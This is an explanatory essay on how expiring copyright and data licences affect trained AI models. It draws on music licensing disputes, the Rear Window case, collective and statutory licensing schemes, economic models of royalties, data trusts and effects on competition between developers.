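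Overall, the removal made no significant difference to demand for Universal's music. Demand rose 2 to 3 percent for songs that had been on TikTok and fell about 2 percent for Universal songs that had never been there. Most of that fall came from artists who had some of their songs on TikTok, so people had probably been discovering these artists there and then looking up their other songs. The songs that gained were far more popular, and the study estimates that staying off TikTok would earn Universal an extra $317 million a year from Spotify alone, compared with the roughly $111 million TikTok had been paying it.

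The $317 million looks too high. Spotify paid the whole music industry about $9 billion in 2023, and Universal has about a third of the market, so a 3 percent gain would be worth about $90 million. The data also include a day on which one track supposedly had 231 billion streams, or more than 28 for every person alive. Errors like that distort the dollar total more than the percentages, which come from a method that gives extreme values less weight. If other streaming services gained as much as Spotify, leaving TikTok might still have been profitable for Universal. But a working paper by Bairathi and colleagues, which the study cites, found the opposite effect for songs that had been on TikTok.

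Universal could credibly threaten to withhold its music because it would lose little, and perhaps nothing, by refusing. TikTok had no model to rebuild, so it would pay no more than the music's future value to it. It paid more than before, but there's no sign that the price was exorbitant. Much of the immediate harm fell on users, who had made videos while the licence was in force and found them silent the morning after it expired.

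### Series and games that lose their songs

A muted video is a small example of a finished work that depends on a licensed one, and some television series are larger examples. *WKRP in Cincinnati*, an American comedy that ran from 1978 to 1982, was set in a radio station and used real hits. The producers had licensed many of them for only a limited number of years. Later reruns and a 2007 DVD had generic tunes in place of much of the music.

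Replacing the songs was hardest in scenes where characters talked over them. The voices and music were on the same soundtrack, so removing the music also removed the dialogue, and soundalike actors had to re-record some lines. In 2014 another distributor licensed most of the original songs for a new DVD set.

Games usually store each song as a separate file. *Grand Theft Auto IV* came out in April 2008 with hundreds of songs on its fictional radio stations. Ten years later some of the licences ran out, and the game's maker, Rockstar, deleted those songs in a software update, including from copies people had already bought. Rockstar also added new songs to one of the stations. The rest of the game kept working, much as a language model could if its developer deleted a separately trained expert.

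The makers of *Alan Wake*, a 2010 thriller game, took the whole game off sale in May 2017 because their music licences were expiring. It returned in October 2018 after they had renewed the rights. People who had already bought the game could keep playing it. A contract for training data could similarly stop a developer from distributing a downloadable model when the licence ends, but let people keep using the copies they have. A model that runs on the developer's own computers is different, because the developer supplies it again each time it answers a user.

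Expired licences for a few songs kept the video game *Alan Wake* off the market for 17 months, though the songs were a small part of what players were paying for. Producers who can afford it now often buy music rights that never expire. This fits bargaining theory, which predicts that a buyer who expects trouble at renewal will pay more at the start or choose a different song.

### *Rear Window* and the story it came from

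A producer can replace a song on a soundtrack, but not the plot of a film. Cornell Woolrich published the short story "It Had to Be Murder" in 1942, when American copyright lasted 28 years and the author could renew it for another 28. In 1945 he sold the film rights to six stories, including this one, for $9,250. He also promised to renew the copyrights and transfer the film rights for the second term. In 1953 a company formed by the actor James Stewart and the director Alfred Hitchcock bought the film rights to "It Had to Be Murder" for $10,000 and made it into *Rear Window*.

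Woolrich died in 1968, before he could renew the copyright. Under American law, his promise about the second term did not bind his estate, which received the renewed copyright. A literary agent, Sheldon Abend, bought the rights from the estate for $650 and a tenth of his proceeds from them. The film's owners kept showing it. Abend sued them in 1974 and dropped the case for $25,000.

Three years later, a New York court decided in a similar dispute that a film made with permission could stay in use after the permission lapsed. It reasoned that a filmmaker often contributes at least as much as the original author, and can't know in advance who will inherit the author's rights. Stewart and Hitchcock's side then re-released *Rear Window* in cinemas and on video and made $12 million. Abend sued again and asked for half of the future gross proceeds after advertising costs.

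Abend won in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the majority held that the filmmakers owned what they had added but still needed permission for what they had taken from Woolrich, even if the two were "inseparably intertwined". The filmmakers objected that owners of the original works might demand exorbitant sums or keep films from the public. The court replied that a high asking price is only the start of bargaining, and that Congress had created the second term so that authors could renegotiate once everyone knew what a work was worth.

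Abend's demand fits the theory of hold-up well. In 1953 the filmmakers could have bought a different story, so they paid $10,000. By the 1980s there was no version of *Rear Window* without Woolrich's plot, and they would have paid up to everything the film could still earn. They were worse off than an AI developer, which can at least retrain its model.

The size of that threat depended on what a court would order. The appeals court had already said that Abend should receive money, and that a ban on showing the film would be unjust to its owners and a loss to the public. The Supreme Court didn't review that part. An owner who can win only money can't threaten to take the whole work off the market, so a court could limit hold-up over AI models by awarding only money. A developer would find it harder to ask for that remedy if its contract expressly required withdrawal.

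The *Stewart* ruling matters most if a model's weights contain protected text, as the Munich court held in GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics. If other courts accept that, *Stewart* offers little help to a developer whose licence has ended and who argues that it can't separate the text from the rest of the model. Anyone who reads Woolrich's story can recognise it in the film, but a publisher would still have to prove that the model had memorised its articles.

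### The exception for existing works

American law treats an existing film more generously when authors use a different right, the right to end an old grant. When Congress rewrote copyright law in 1976, it extended the protection of older works by 19 years and let authors take back their rights for those years. Authors can also end most grants they have made since 1978 once 35 years have passed. They can't give up either right in advance.

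This right has an exception for derivative works, which are works based on earlier ones, such as films and translations. The owner of a derivative work made before the grant ended can keep using it "under the terms of the grant", but can't make new ones from the original work. If Woolrich's heirs had ended a valid grant in this way, the studio could have kept showing *Rear Window* but couldn't have remade it. If the original contract had included a royalty, the studio would still owe it.

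If the exception applied to models, the licence would sit on the third rung of the ladder, a ban on new derived models. The developer would keep paying whatever fee the contract had set for using the existing model, but the publisher could no longer demand a share of the cost of retraining.

A developer can't count on this exception. It applies when an author uses the statutory right to end a grant, not when a three-year licence expires. It is also unsettled whether a model is a derivative work of everything in its training set. However, the two sides could write a similar rule into their contract.

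Whether a rights holder should be able to stop the use of a trained model when a licence ends depends on how much their work contributed to it. The Supreme Court pointed out that a rule letting every derivative work stay in use would be unfair to the author of a book that someone had merely condensed, because the author had written nearly everything of value in the shorter version. A general model trained on one farming weekly among millions of sources is at the other extreme, so the case for letting it stay in use is strong. A speech model that imitates a single voice actor is much closer to the condensed book.

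### Why a model is harder to switch off than a song

In most of the music disputes, the buyer stopped benefiting from the music as soon as it stopped using it, so a licence's end date mattered. TikTok could mute Universal's songs overnight, and a radio station only had to pick a different record. The farming weekly's archive, however, would go on improving the developer's model after the licence ended, unless the contract required removal.

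Music companies can also count how often people use each song. Spotify records a stream once someone has listened for 30 seconds, so it can pay more for popular songs. The companies still have to choose the right thing to count. TikTok's old deal paid for each video that used a song, regardless of how many people watched it. Nobody has a comparable count of how often a model draws on one article. A developer could pay publishers a fixed share of its revenue, as radio stations paid ASCAP, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money among them.

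A developer that had to withdraw its model when the licence expired would be in a position like that of *Rear Window*'s owners. If it instead had to remove the data at the next planned release, the situation would be closer to the TikTok dispute, because the publisher could charge only for future use.

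## Licensing through collectives, statutory schemes and data trusts

If a blog is worth $7 to a developer, it isn't worth spending $50 on a contract to license it, let alone on a new one every three years. If one organisation licensed a million blogs together, the paperwork would cost almost nothing per blog. Music licensing has worked this way for about a century, and publishers, authors and governments are now trying to do the same for AI training. Pooling also changes who can end a licence, which could be a single author, an organisation acting for thousands of authors, or nobody, depending on the design.

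A collective management organisation licenses works on behalf of many owners and shares out the fees. An extended collective licence also covers owners who never joined, usually with a right to opt out. Under a statutory licence, the law gives permission to anyone who pays a set or regulated fee. A levy is a charge on AI products or revenue, and a collecting body distributes the proceeds. In a data trust, trustees manage data or data rights for contributors and owe them a legal duty. The members of a data cooperative own and run it, while a bargaining unit only negotiates for its members, as a trade union does.

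| Arrangement | Who can join or leave | Who sets the price | How the money is divided | What leaving does to a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective | Owners opt in and can leave | The collective and the developer, sometimes with a tribunal to settle disputes | By the collective's own formula | Nothing, unless the licence requires removal |
| Extended collective licence | Every owner in the category is in until they opt out | The collective and the developer, with state approval | As above, with a share for non-members | Unsettled |
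| Statutory licence or levy | Nobody can leave | A public authority or the legislature | By rules in the law | Nothing, because nobody can leave |
| Data trust | People choose a trust and can leave it | The trustees negotiate | As the trust's founding document directs | Depends on the licence and on data protection law |
| Cooperative or bargaining unit | Members join and leave under its rules | The group and the developer | As the members decide | Nothing, unless the licence requires removal |

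### Voluntary collectives

Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has sold licences for photocopying and scanning for about 40 years. Its new AI licence lets developers use published text for training, fine-tuning or retrieval. CLA had planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that publishers began opting in only in March 2026. At that point, CLA had built an online store for their content but was still in early discussions with AI companies. The law firm Wiggin describes the scheme as wholly voluntary, and CLA promises publishers in *AI Solution* that they can still make direct deals.

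CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* offers developers an indemnity, meaning CLA would cover them if someone else sued them for infringement. It gives no price and has no rule for a model trained on the work of a publisher that later leaves the scheme. A buyer should ask whether the indemnity would still cover that model, because a lawsuit could come years after the publisher leaves.

The Copyright Clearance Center, an American counterpart of CLA, started smaller in 2024 by adding internal AI use to the annual licence that companies buy so their staff can share articles. Finland's Kopiosto has extended its copying licence in the same way. Kopiosto's *Frequently asked questions about the AI extension* explains that pasting someone's article into a chatbot for a summary already involves copying it. These licences are easier to sell than training licences because the customers already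 have a contract. They are also easier to end because staff can stop pasting in articles.

In music, the Swedish society STIM announced what it called the world's first collective AI licence in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a start-up whose users make songs with AI. The licence requires software from the company Sureel that estimates which songs in the training data influenced each new one. A few months earlier, STIM and the other Nordic music societies had agreed on the principles set out in Teosto's *Nordic Music CMOs Present Joint Principles for Licensing AI* (2025). They want separate licences for training a model, running a service on it and using its output.

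Licensing these stages separately could solve part of the problem of expiry. If a music generator's permission to train ran out in 2030, the society could no longer charge for training, but a service that kept using the old model would still need a licence to run it. GEMA, the German society, proposed something similar in 2024. It asked for 30 percent of an AI provider's net revenue, which the provider would pay for as long as its generator ran, plus a share of what the generated songs later earned from streaming or public performance. But a society can charge for running a model only if the developer agrees or a court holds that running it needs permission. OpenAI and Suno didn't agree, and GEMA sued both.

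News publishers have formed several groups with different roles. SPUR, founded by the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph, develops technical standards and a licensing framework but won't set prices or sign licences. The RSL Collective offers AI companies all its members' content for a single price. When the Reuters Institute described its licence as not yet active, the collective had about 1,500 members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit. Members would be able to opt content in and out in real time and refuse particular AI companies. Real-time opt-outs are practical for retrieval, but no developer could remove an article from a model's weights that quickly.

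In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective with a "Spotify-like" model (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Publishers are paid according to how an AI product uses their content and whether it credits them. Such use and crediting mostly happen when a user asks a question, so this deal too suits retrieval better than training.

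### Whether voluntary licensing can cover enough

Tom West, who runs the publishers' organisation behind the British scheme, gave Tobitt three reasons to expect AI companies to buy licences: publishers are getting better at blocking crawlers, a licence is quicker than a lawsuit, and developers need people to keep writing. He also rejected the complaint that clearing so many permissions is too hard, saying that collecting societies have done it for decades. He thinks a collective will be most useful for niche material that belongs to many small owners.

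Sceptics mainly object that a voluntary scheme covers only the owners who have heard of it and joined. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* argues that small creators often lack the time to join, so the catalogue stays incomplete and a developer that buys the licence can still be sued by owners outside the scheme. Large developers can also license directly from large publishers, which leaves the collective with less to sell. A 2025 EU survey found that collective licences for AI training were still rare in Europe.

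West's argument is stronger for a developer that wants a good collection of farming magazines than for one that wants permission for the whole web. A developer collecting magazines can license those on offer and leave out the rest, but one that trains on the whole web with a licence covering 60 percent of it still faces the legal risk on the other 40 percent.

Authors seem willing to join a collective licence. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81 percent of respondents would welcome one, and 72 percent would prefer to keep a right to opt out. The authors' society that ran the survey stands to administer such a licence, and its members are more likely than other writers to approve of one. Still, the 72 percent figure suggests that a scheme without an opt-out would lose some support.

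### Dividing the fee

Suppose a collective receives $10 million from a developer and spends $1 million on administration. A farming weekly supplied 1 percent of the words in the collection but 3 percent of the passages the developer's assistant cites. The weekly receives $90,000 if the collective divides the remaining $9 million by word count, and $270,000 if it divides the money by citations.

Payment by the word rewards publishers for padding their articles and for uploading text that a model wrote. Payment by citation ignores any improvement the model gained from training on the archive, so a publisher whose old articles made the model better at reasoning about crops might earn nothing. ProRata, a company that builds AI search boxes for publishers' websites, shares half its advertising revenue according to how much of each answer came from each publisher. It can do this because it knows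 which articles the system retrieved.

Attribution software such as Sureel's is meant to make a similar calculation for training. But the only direct test of how much one song influenced a model is to train another model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every song. Songwriters therefore have to rely on estimates, which they will presumably dispute.

Under any formula, the publisher or record label may keep the money instead of passing it on to creators. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes research on two possible remedies, levies and residual rights, which would let authors be paid even after selling their copyright. In the British scheme, the authors' society is a partner with the publishers, so writers at least have someone to argue for their share.

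### Extended collective licences

Denmark approved the first extended collective licence for AI on December 8, 2025. Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that the approval lets the organisation Tekst & Node license literary works for AI tools used inside schools, companies and public institutions. The licence doesn't allow anyone to train a model for sale to the public.

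A Danish author who doesn't want their work used for AI training has to opt out twice, first from the European exception for text and data mining and then from the collective licence. An author who forgets the first opt-out loses control of the work and isn't paid for its use, while one who forgets only the second still gets paid.

Governments can also put an end date on these schemes. The Finnish government approves each organisation for a fixed period. The Ministry of Education and Culture's *Extended collective licensing* lists Kopiosto's approval for internal communication as running from 2025 to 2029. Finnish copyright owners can usually prohibit use of their work, but they can't prohibit photocopying or the retransmission of broadcasts.

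In November 2024 Spain's government published a draft decree that would have created an extended licence for training generative AI, but withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. The draft would have required developers to "cease using" a work within ten working days of an opt-out. Wolters Kluwer notes that it didn't explain how this would apply to models already on the market.

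A developer can delete a file within ten working days, but that is far too little time to train a model. If "using" a work included running a model trained on it, one novelist could have forced a developer to withdraw its main model, at a cost of $555 million in the earlier example. If "using" meant only new training, the novelist's opt-out would not have affected that model. A workable decree would need an intermediate rule, such as removal at the next release.

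National schemes have further limits. A Danish licence is valid only in Denmark, but a developer trains one model for many countries. A developer that has signed a direct deal with a publisher might have to pay for the same articles again through the collective.

It is also unclear which uses collectives may license. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) asks whether Nordic organisations meet their duties under EU law when their licences cover uses that a copyright exception already allows. If the EU's highest court accepts the advocate general's provisional view that the exception normally covers training, developers will need a collective licence only for works whose owners have opted out. Danish law would still let an extended licence cover uses outside the exceptions. An owner who wants to be paid for use that the exception covers would have to opt out first.

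### The case for a statutory fee

A committee of the European Parliament commissioned an economic comparison of the main options, which Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, carried out with a mathematical model. The model distinguishes the stock of works that already exist from the flow of new ones. Paying for the stock can't produce any more of it, so Peukert sees payment mainly as a way to keep new work coming. The value of AI to its users is:

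*value of AI = (share of works available)^γ × stock of works × freshness^m*

Freshness is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace what has gone out of date, capped at 1. The exponent γ sets how sharply AI's value falls when works are left out, and m sets how much users care about fresh material. For example, if owners withdraw 20 percent of the stock and γ is 1.5, AI loses 28 percent of its value. If creators produce only half the new work needed and m is 0.5, it loses 29 percent.

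Creators in the model produce less when AI companies use their work without paying. Peukert cites four studies of stock-photo websites, which found that the number of new images fell by around 20 percent after events such as a site releasing its pictures for AI training. Royalties set as a percentage of AI companies' sales can pay for the missing work. Royalties higher than needed for this make AI more expensive without making it better.

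| Policy | Works available for training | Money for new work | Total benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use, with an opt-out | Fewer, because some owners withdraw | None | $73.9 billion |
| Free use, without an opt-out | All | None | $79.8 billion |
| Licensing market, with equal bargaining power | Only what owners license | Yes | $84.6 billion |
| Statutory licence | All | Yes | $98.8 billion |

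Europe's present system is closest to free use with an opt-out, which ranks last because it shrinks the stock and pays nobody. Peukert calls the figures illustrative and has published a tool that lets anyone change the assumptions. Peukert also finds that, whatever the exact figures, setting the fee slightly too high causes a loss that starts small and grows with the square of the error, while setting it too low causes an immediate shortfall in new work and a loss that grows in proportion to the error. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err on the high side.

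The gap between a statutory licence and a licensing market is less convincing. Under the statutory licence, creators receive $2.2 billion and AI companies keep $2.3 billion. Since the companies in the model have no other costs, the royalty rate is:

*2.2 ÷ (2.2 + 2.3) ≈ 49 percent of sales*

Peukert describes the ideal royalty as modest, but half of all sales is a large share. In the modelled licensing market, creators receive $32.2 billion and AI companies $1.3 billion, which implies a royalty of about 96 percent. This royalty raises prices for users, which explains much of the licensing market's poor performance. Real owners have had far less bargaining power. By Peukert's count, licensing deals were worth at least $300 million in total by September 2025.

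These rates are high partly because the model relies on an estimate that AI gave American users $97 billion of benefit a year but earned companies only $7 billion. AI revenue has since grown far beyond that. If sales were $100 billion, the same $2.2 billion for creators would need a royalty of only about 2 percent. Higher revenue makes a statutory fee look more practical than it does in Peukert's figures, but it also means the estimate of a $14 billion advantage over a licensing market could be much too high or too low.

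In the model, creators' income after costs falls from $32.2 billion in the licensing market to about $3 million under the statutory licence, because the fee covers only the cost of producing new work. For the farming weekly, the fee might fund next year's issues but would pay nothing for sixty years of old ones. The model also includes no value for being able to refuse. Peukert argues that owners who withdraw ignore the harm to everyone else, since models trained on unrepresentative data can give biased answers. That is a reasonable argument for limiting withdrawals, but an author who objects to AI on principle would not accept a royalty as compensation for losing the choice.

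A statutory licence removes the problems of expiry. The regulator would review the fee from time to time, but permission would never run out, so no developer would have to retrain a model and no owner could demand a share of the retraining bill. An Indian government committee proposed a system like this in December 2025. Developers would get a mandatory blanket licence and pay royalties when they made money from their models, and owners would have no right to withhold their work.

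### Why the European Parliament chose a voluntary route

The Parliament didn't follow Peukert's advice. In its resolution of March 10, 2026, it asked the European Commission to support voluntary collective licensing for each sector. It also called for full transparency about training data. If a developer failed to provide this, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it showed otherwise. The EU's intellectual property office would handle opt-outs.

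The three-step test in international copyright law is one obstacle to a statutory licence. It lets a country limit an author's exclusive rights only in certain special cases, and only if the limit doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. A licence covering almost everything ever published may not count as a special case. Wolters Kluwer's analysis suggests that a scheme limited to copying for training might pass the second step, because each work in a huge training set earns so little. But that scheme wouldn't protect a developer whose model reproduced a licensed article for a user.

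A broader scheme would protect the developer but be more likely to fail the test. Wolters Kluwer prefers better technical systems for voluntary licences, modelled on online advertising, where computers handle billions of tiny transactions a day. Such a system could record end dates and send out renewals at almost no cost, but it couldn't make retraining cheaper.

### Why strong individual rights may not be enough

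Peukert worries that creators with strong rights would charge too much. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) concludes that creators would receive too little. The conclusions differ because, in the paper's model, a single AI company sets the price and each creator decides how much effort to make.

Every user's question has a best possible answer, and each creator's work is an imperfect measurement of it. More effort makes the measurement more precise, and the AI company combines all the measurements. If N creators each produce work of quality k, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the combined quality is:

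*combined quality = N × k ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

Twelve farming weeklies of quality 1 with unrelated errors would give a combined quality of 12. If the correlation were 0.5, because they mostly covered the same news in the same way, the combined quality would be only 1.8. A developer that had bought two or three of them would gain very little from the others. The price it offers falls accordingly:

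*price per unit of quality = 1 ÷ (2 × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))*

That comes to 0.50 for the unrelated weeklies and 0.08 for the similar ones. Farboodi and colleagues call this information leakage, because each weekly that sells its archive also reveals some of the information the others had to sell.

In the model, creators invest exactly half as much as would be best for society, even if negotiating costs nothing. To persuade creators to improve their work, the company has to raise the price it pays for all of it, including the part they would have produced anyway. Quality therefore costs the company twice what it costs the creators, so the company buys half as much of it. Free use does worse still, because creators then earn nothing and so stop producing.

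Farboodi and colleagues' proof points to the company's market power as the only cause of the shortfall, although they also blame the similarity between creators. Creators still invest half the ideal amount when the correlation between them is zero. Greater similarity lowers the price they receive, but it also lowers the ideal amount, so they still invest half of it. Several developers competing for the same archive would presumably pay more than one would.

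Creators of original work lose most. They cut their investment to half the ideal level, while creators of conventional work keep theirs at about 79 percent or more, according to the proof. Conventional work never justified much extra effort, so a low price changes it less. Farboodi and colleagues expect this to make human writing more uniform over time and then to make models worse, though they haven't yet proved these long-run effects.

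Their remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for everyone, like the American music societies. It would charge developers a low price for each additional amount of data and a high fixed fee for access, so that using more data cost little but using none of it was the only way to avoid paying. It would then pay each creator:

*payment = (1 − tax) × usage revenue + bonus rate × originality × cost of producing the work*

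If two creators each earn $1,000 from usage and spend $2,000 on their work, then with a 10 percent tax and a bonus rate of 0.5, one with an originality score of 0.8 receives $1,700 and one with a score of 0.1 receives $1,000. The scheme depends on measuring originality and costs, and every member has an incentive to overstate both. The conventional majority might also vote to abolish the bonus, so Farboodi and colleagues are considering extra votes for original creators. They leave open whether membership should be compulsory, and they have not yet run their planned simulation comparing the design with the alternatives.

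A fixed fee would suit revocable licences. If a developer pays mainly for access to the whole collection, one member's departure barely changes the bill, and the intermediary doesn't have to work out a refund each time someone leaves. A member also can't demand more from the developer by threatening to leave, because the intermediary does the bargaining.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

Copyright collectives are of little use to people whose data isn't a creative work, such as patients or drivers. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed trusts for them. European law already gives individuals rights to see their personal data, move it elsewhere and sometimes have it erased, but one person seldom has the time or leverage to use them. Under the proposal, people would place these rights with professional trustees, who would have to act in their interest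 and could be taken to court if they didn't. People could choose among many trusts with different aims, such as supporting medical research or earning money for members, and could switch between them.

Trustees could negotiate an AI training licence, check that the developer complied with it, and withdraw everyone's data together if it didn't. But they couldn't promise that the data would stay, because each member would keep the right to withdraw consent. The developer would therefore need a plan for removing individual members' data, even under a ten-year licence.

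The early pilots dealt with more basic problems. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, completed three in 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich. Its legal advisers concluded that trust law was a poor fit, partly because data isn't property that a trustee can hold. Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal partly avoids this objection because their trustees would hold people's rights rather than the data.

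A later British project, backed by the Data Trusts Initiative, examined what patients who had refused to share their doctors' records would want from a trust. More than a million people in England had opted out in the summer of 2021, when the health service planned to collect those records centrally. Studying these patients is a good way to find out whether more control would persuade people to opt back in, but the project did not run a trust. None of these pilots licensed data for training a commercial language model.

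UK Biobank has much more experience of withdrawals, though it is a charity and not a data trust in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense. Participants can choose "no further use", which excludes their data from new research but leaves finished analyses unchanged. This is close to the weakest end-of-term rule, and participants, who mostly joined to help medical research, have accepted it. People who joined a trust to be paid, or to keep control of their voice, might expect a stronger rule.

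A data cooperative protects its contributors and also gives them votes. The members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, decide individually which research projects can use their records. Individual consent is easy to arrange for a study with a few hundred participants. A developer of general models would find it harder to ask every member about each new model, so the cooperative would probably have to agree on standing terms by majority vote.

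In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li propose something closer to a union, in which journalists, researchers and artists negotiate with AI companies together because each of them is easy to replace alone. They suggest building tools that let members keep data on their own computers, estimating what each contribution is worth, and passing laws that support trusted intermediaries. They argue for this approach but don't test it.

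Keeping the data on members' computers would make a ban on new training easier to enforce, since the developer would have no file to reuse. Removing what a model had already learned would still require a method such as FlexOlmo's separate experts.

### Whether pooling creates a stronger holdout

Owners can gain bargaining power by pooling their right to withdraw. If the licence requires removal only at a planned release, the twelve farming weeklies from earlier could get at most $100,000 each by bargaining separately, or $1.2 million in total. A collective that could withdraw all twelve could get up to $12 million, ten times as much.

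If removal instead requires an extra training run, one weekly can threaten the developer with the whole $255 million bill and ask for up to $255.1 million. The collective could ask for $267 million, less than 5 percent more. As with the ten licensors earlier, a developer that dealt with the weeklies one after another and didn't look ahead could pay far more, about $3.1 billion. Pooling therefore makes the developer much safer when removal is expensive, provided that the members give up the right to force removal on their own. If they keep it, the developer faces their threats as well as the collective's.

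In Denmark, one organisation negotiates for nearly all the country's news publishers, including the public broadcaster, and none of them has a deal with OpenAI. The organisation's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish news but won't pay for it. Her organisation sued OpenAI in February 2026. Negotiating together has stopped OpenAI from signing up one big publisher and ignoring the rest, but the publishers still haven't been paid. They have no licence to revoke, so they depend on the court for any power over models that OpenAI has already trained.

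A collective can let members leave without giving each of them control over a finished model. When a songwriter resigns from ASCAP, the songs generally stay covered by existing licences until those licences end. A training collective could adopt a similar rule and remove a departing author's books from the training data at the developer's next release. The collective would still give up part of its members' power, because they could not withdraw all their works between releases.

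British law may prevent a collecting society from enforcing a licence's end date. A business whose licence is about to expire can ask the Copyright Tribunal to decide whether it is reasonable for the licence to end. The licence stays in force while the tribunal considers the case, and the tribunal can extend it on terms it thinks reasonable. This presumably applies to CLA's training licence, so a developer could keep using its model after the end date while it argued about the fee. A publisher that wants the end date to be final would do better to license its archive directly.

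## Who ends up controlling the models

A publisher that licenses its archive directly can insist on a final end date, but that date threatens some developers much more than others.

### Large and small developers

Suppose two developers have trained similar models on the farming archive. The large developer has AI sales of $10 billion a year and the small one $200 million. Both licences end between releases, so each developer must either renew or spend $255 million on a clean replacement. The replacement would cost the large developer nine days' sales and the small one 15 months' sales.

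The publisher can't get $255 million from a developer that doesn't have it. If the small developer expects its model to earn $60 million before its planned replacement, it would withdraw the model rather than pay more than that. So it may pay a lower fee than the large developer and still lose everything the model would have earned.

Large developers may also release models more often. A developer that trains a new base model every six months can always meet a six-month removal deadline with a planned release, while one that trains a new base model every two years has only a one-in-four chance of meeting it that way.

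| Licence term | Cost to the large developer | Cost to the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed renewal fee of $20 million | 0.2 percent of a year's sales | 10 percent of a year's sales |
| Renewal fee of 0.2 percent of sales | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Clean model required between releases | 2.6 percent of a year's sales | 128 percent of a year's sales |
| Same rule, but small developers can wait for their next release | 2.6 percent of a year's sales | No extra training cost |

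A revenue-based fee is much easier for the small developer to pay, but it doesn't reduce the cost of retraining. The rights holder and the developer may also disagree about what counts as AI revenue, especially if the developer gives away AI answers in a search engine and earns its money from advertising.

A size threshold could let developers with sales under $500 million wait until their next planned release to remove a publisher's material, so the publisher would wait up to two years. The contract should count the sales of the whole corporate group, or a large company could qualify by putting its model in a small subsidiary. It should also give developers that outgrow the threshold time to adjust.

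Pooled removal dates also narrow the gap between small and large developers, because a small developer could hardly afford one extra training run, let alone one for each licensor. Each developer should be able to choose its own date, up to a maximum wait, because a single date for the whole industry would favour whichever developers happened to be releasing a model then.

Weak end-of-term rules also favour established developers. If the farming licence bans only new training, a developer that trained on the archive in 2027 can keep its model and use that model's output to train the next one. A newcomer in 2030 has to buy the archive or do without it. Requiring the established developer to remove the archive and the old model's output from the training data for its next release would put both in the same position without an extra training run.

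End dates can help newcomers when a licence is exclusive, because rivals can bid each time it expires. But the established developer can often outbid them. Suppose it earns $12 million from farming advice if it alone has the archive, and each developer earns $4 million if a newcomer takes over the exclusive licence and competes with it. The established developer would pay up to $8 million to keep the licence, since losing it would cut its earnings from $12 million to $4 million. The newcomer would bid at most $4 million. Banning exclusive deals would do more for competition than shortening their terms.

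*The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) argues that exclusive deals are already concentrating access to data, and that legal uncertainty favours companies with large legal teams. It cites an audit that found missing, incorrect or ambiguous licence information for about 65 percent of datasets in public AI repositories. Expiring licences would make this worse for small developers, who would have to check whether a dataset's licence was still in force as well as what it allowed.

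### Why revocation is hard to combine with released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch the model off when a data licence ends, or replace it with a version retrained without the licensed data. If the developer has published the weights, it can stop offering downloads, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. Publishing a retrained version doesn't remove those copies either.

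The developer could make everyone who downloads the weights promise to delete them on request. It would then have to find all of those users, along with anyone they had given copies to. A clinic that had built a records system on the model, for example, would have little reason to come forward.

A publisher that wants its archive back should therefore price a licence for an open model as a perpetual sale, at $5 million instead of $4 million. It may want much more, because other developers could download the model instead of licensing the archive. If four of them would each have paid $4 million, the publisher could lose another $16 million, so it might refuse any offer below $21 million. A developer that gives its model away probably doesn't have that much to spend on a farming weekly's archive.

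A publisher might refuse to license data for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who has the weights can keep using them whatever the publisher and developer later decide. Strong removal rights would therefore push licensed data towards hosted models. The company that runs a hosted model can raise its price, refuse customers, monitor how they use it or retire it, and the customers have no copy to fall back on.

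Open developers can avoid revocable licences by training on text under open licences, which are usually irrevocable. They could also publish a base model trained on that text and keep an expert trained separately on the farming archive on their own servers, as FlexOlmo's design would permit. When the archive's licence ended, they would delete the expert, and people who had downloaded the base model could keep using it. But the best farming advice would be available only from the hosted version.

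### Training in another country

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can train in another. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* (Huang and Liu, 2026) describes Japan as one of the most permissive countries. Its law allows both commercial and non-commercial AI training, provided the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments that the works express.

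Suppose moving a training run to Japan costs an extra $5 million. A developer facing a $500 million bill for 100,000 books has a strong reason to move, but one facing a $2 million bill for a few magazines would do better to stay and buy the licences. The option to move is therefore worth most to developers that would otherwise license a lot of material, and it limits the total their licensors can charge.

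Moving abroad doesn't release a developer from a contract it has already signed. If it promised to remove the farming archive by autumn 2030, it must do so wherever its computers are. A permissive copyright law also doesn't give it access to an archive that was never on sale. Relocation mostly weakens the position of owners of published work who haven't yet agreed a licence.

A country can try to protect copyright holders by controlling which models companies may sell there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, explains that the European Union restricts the deployment of models trained abroad if their training didn't follow EU copyright law, while Britain has no equivalent restriction. In 2025, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have required models marketed in Britain to comply with British copyright law, including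 during training. Cooper and colleagues think the EU's claim to regulate training abroad is legally doubtful.

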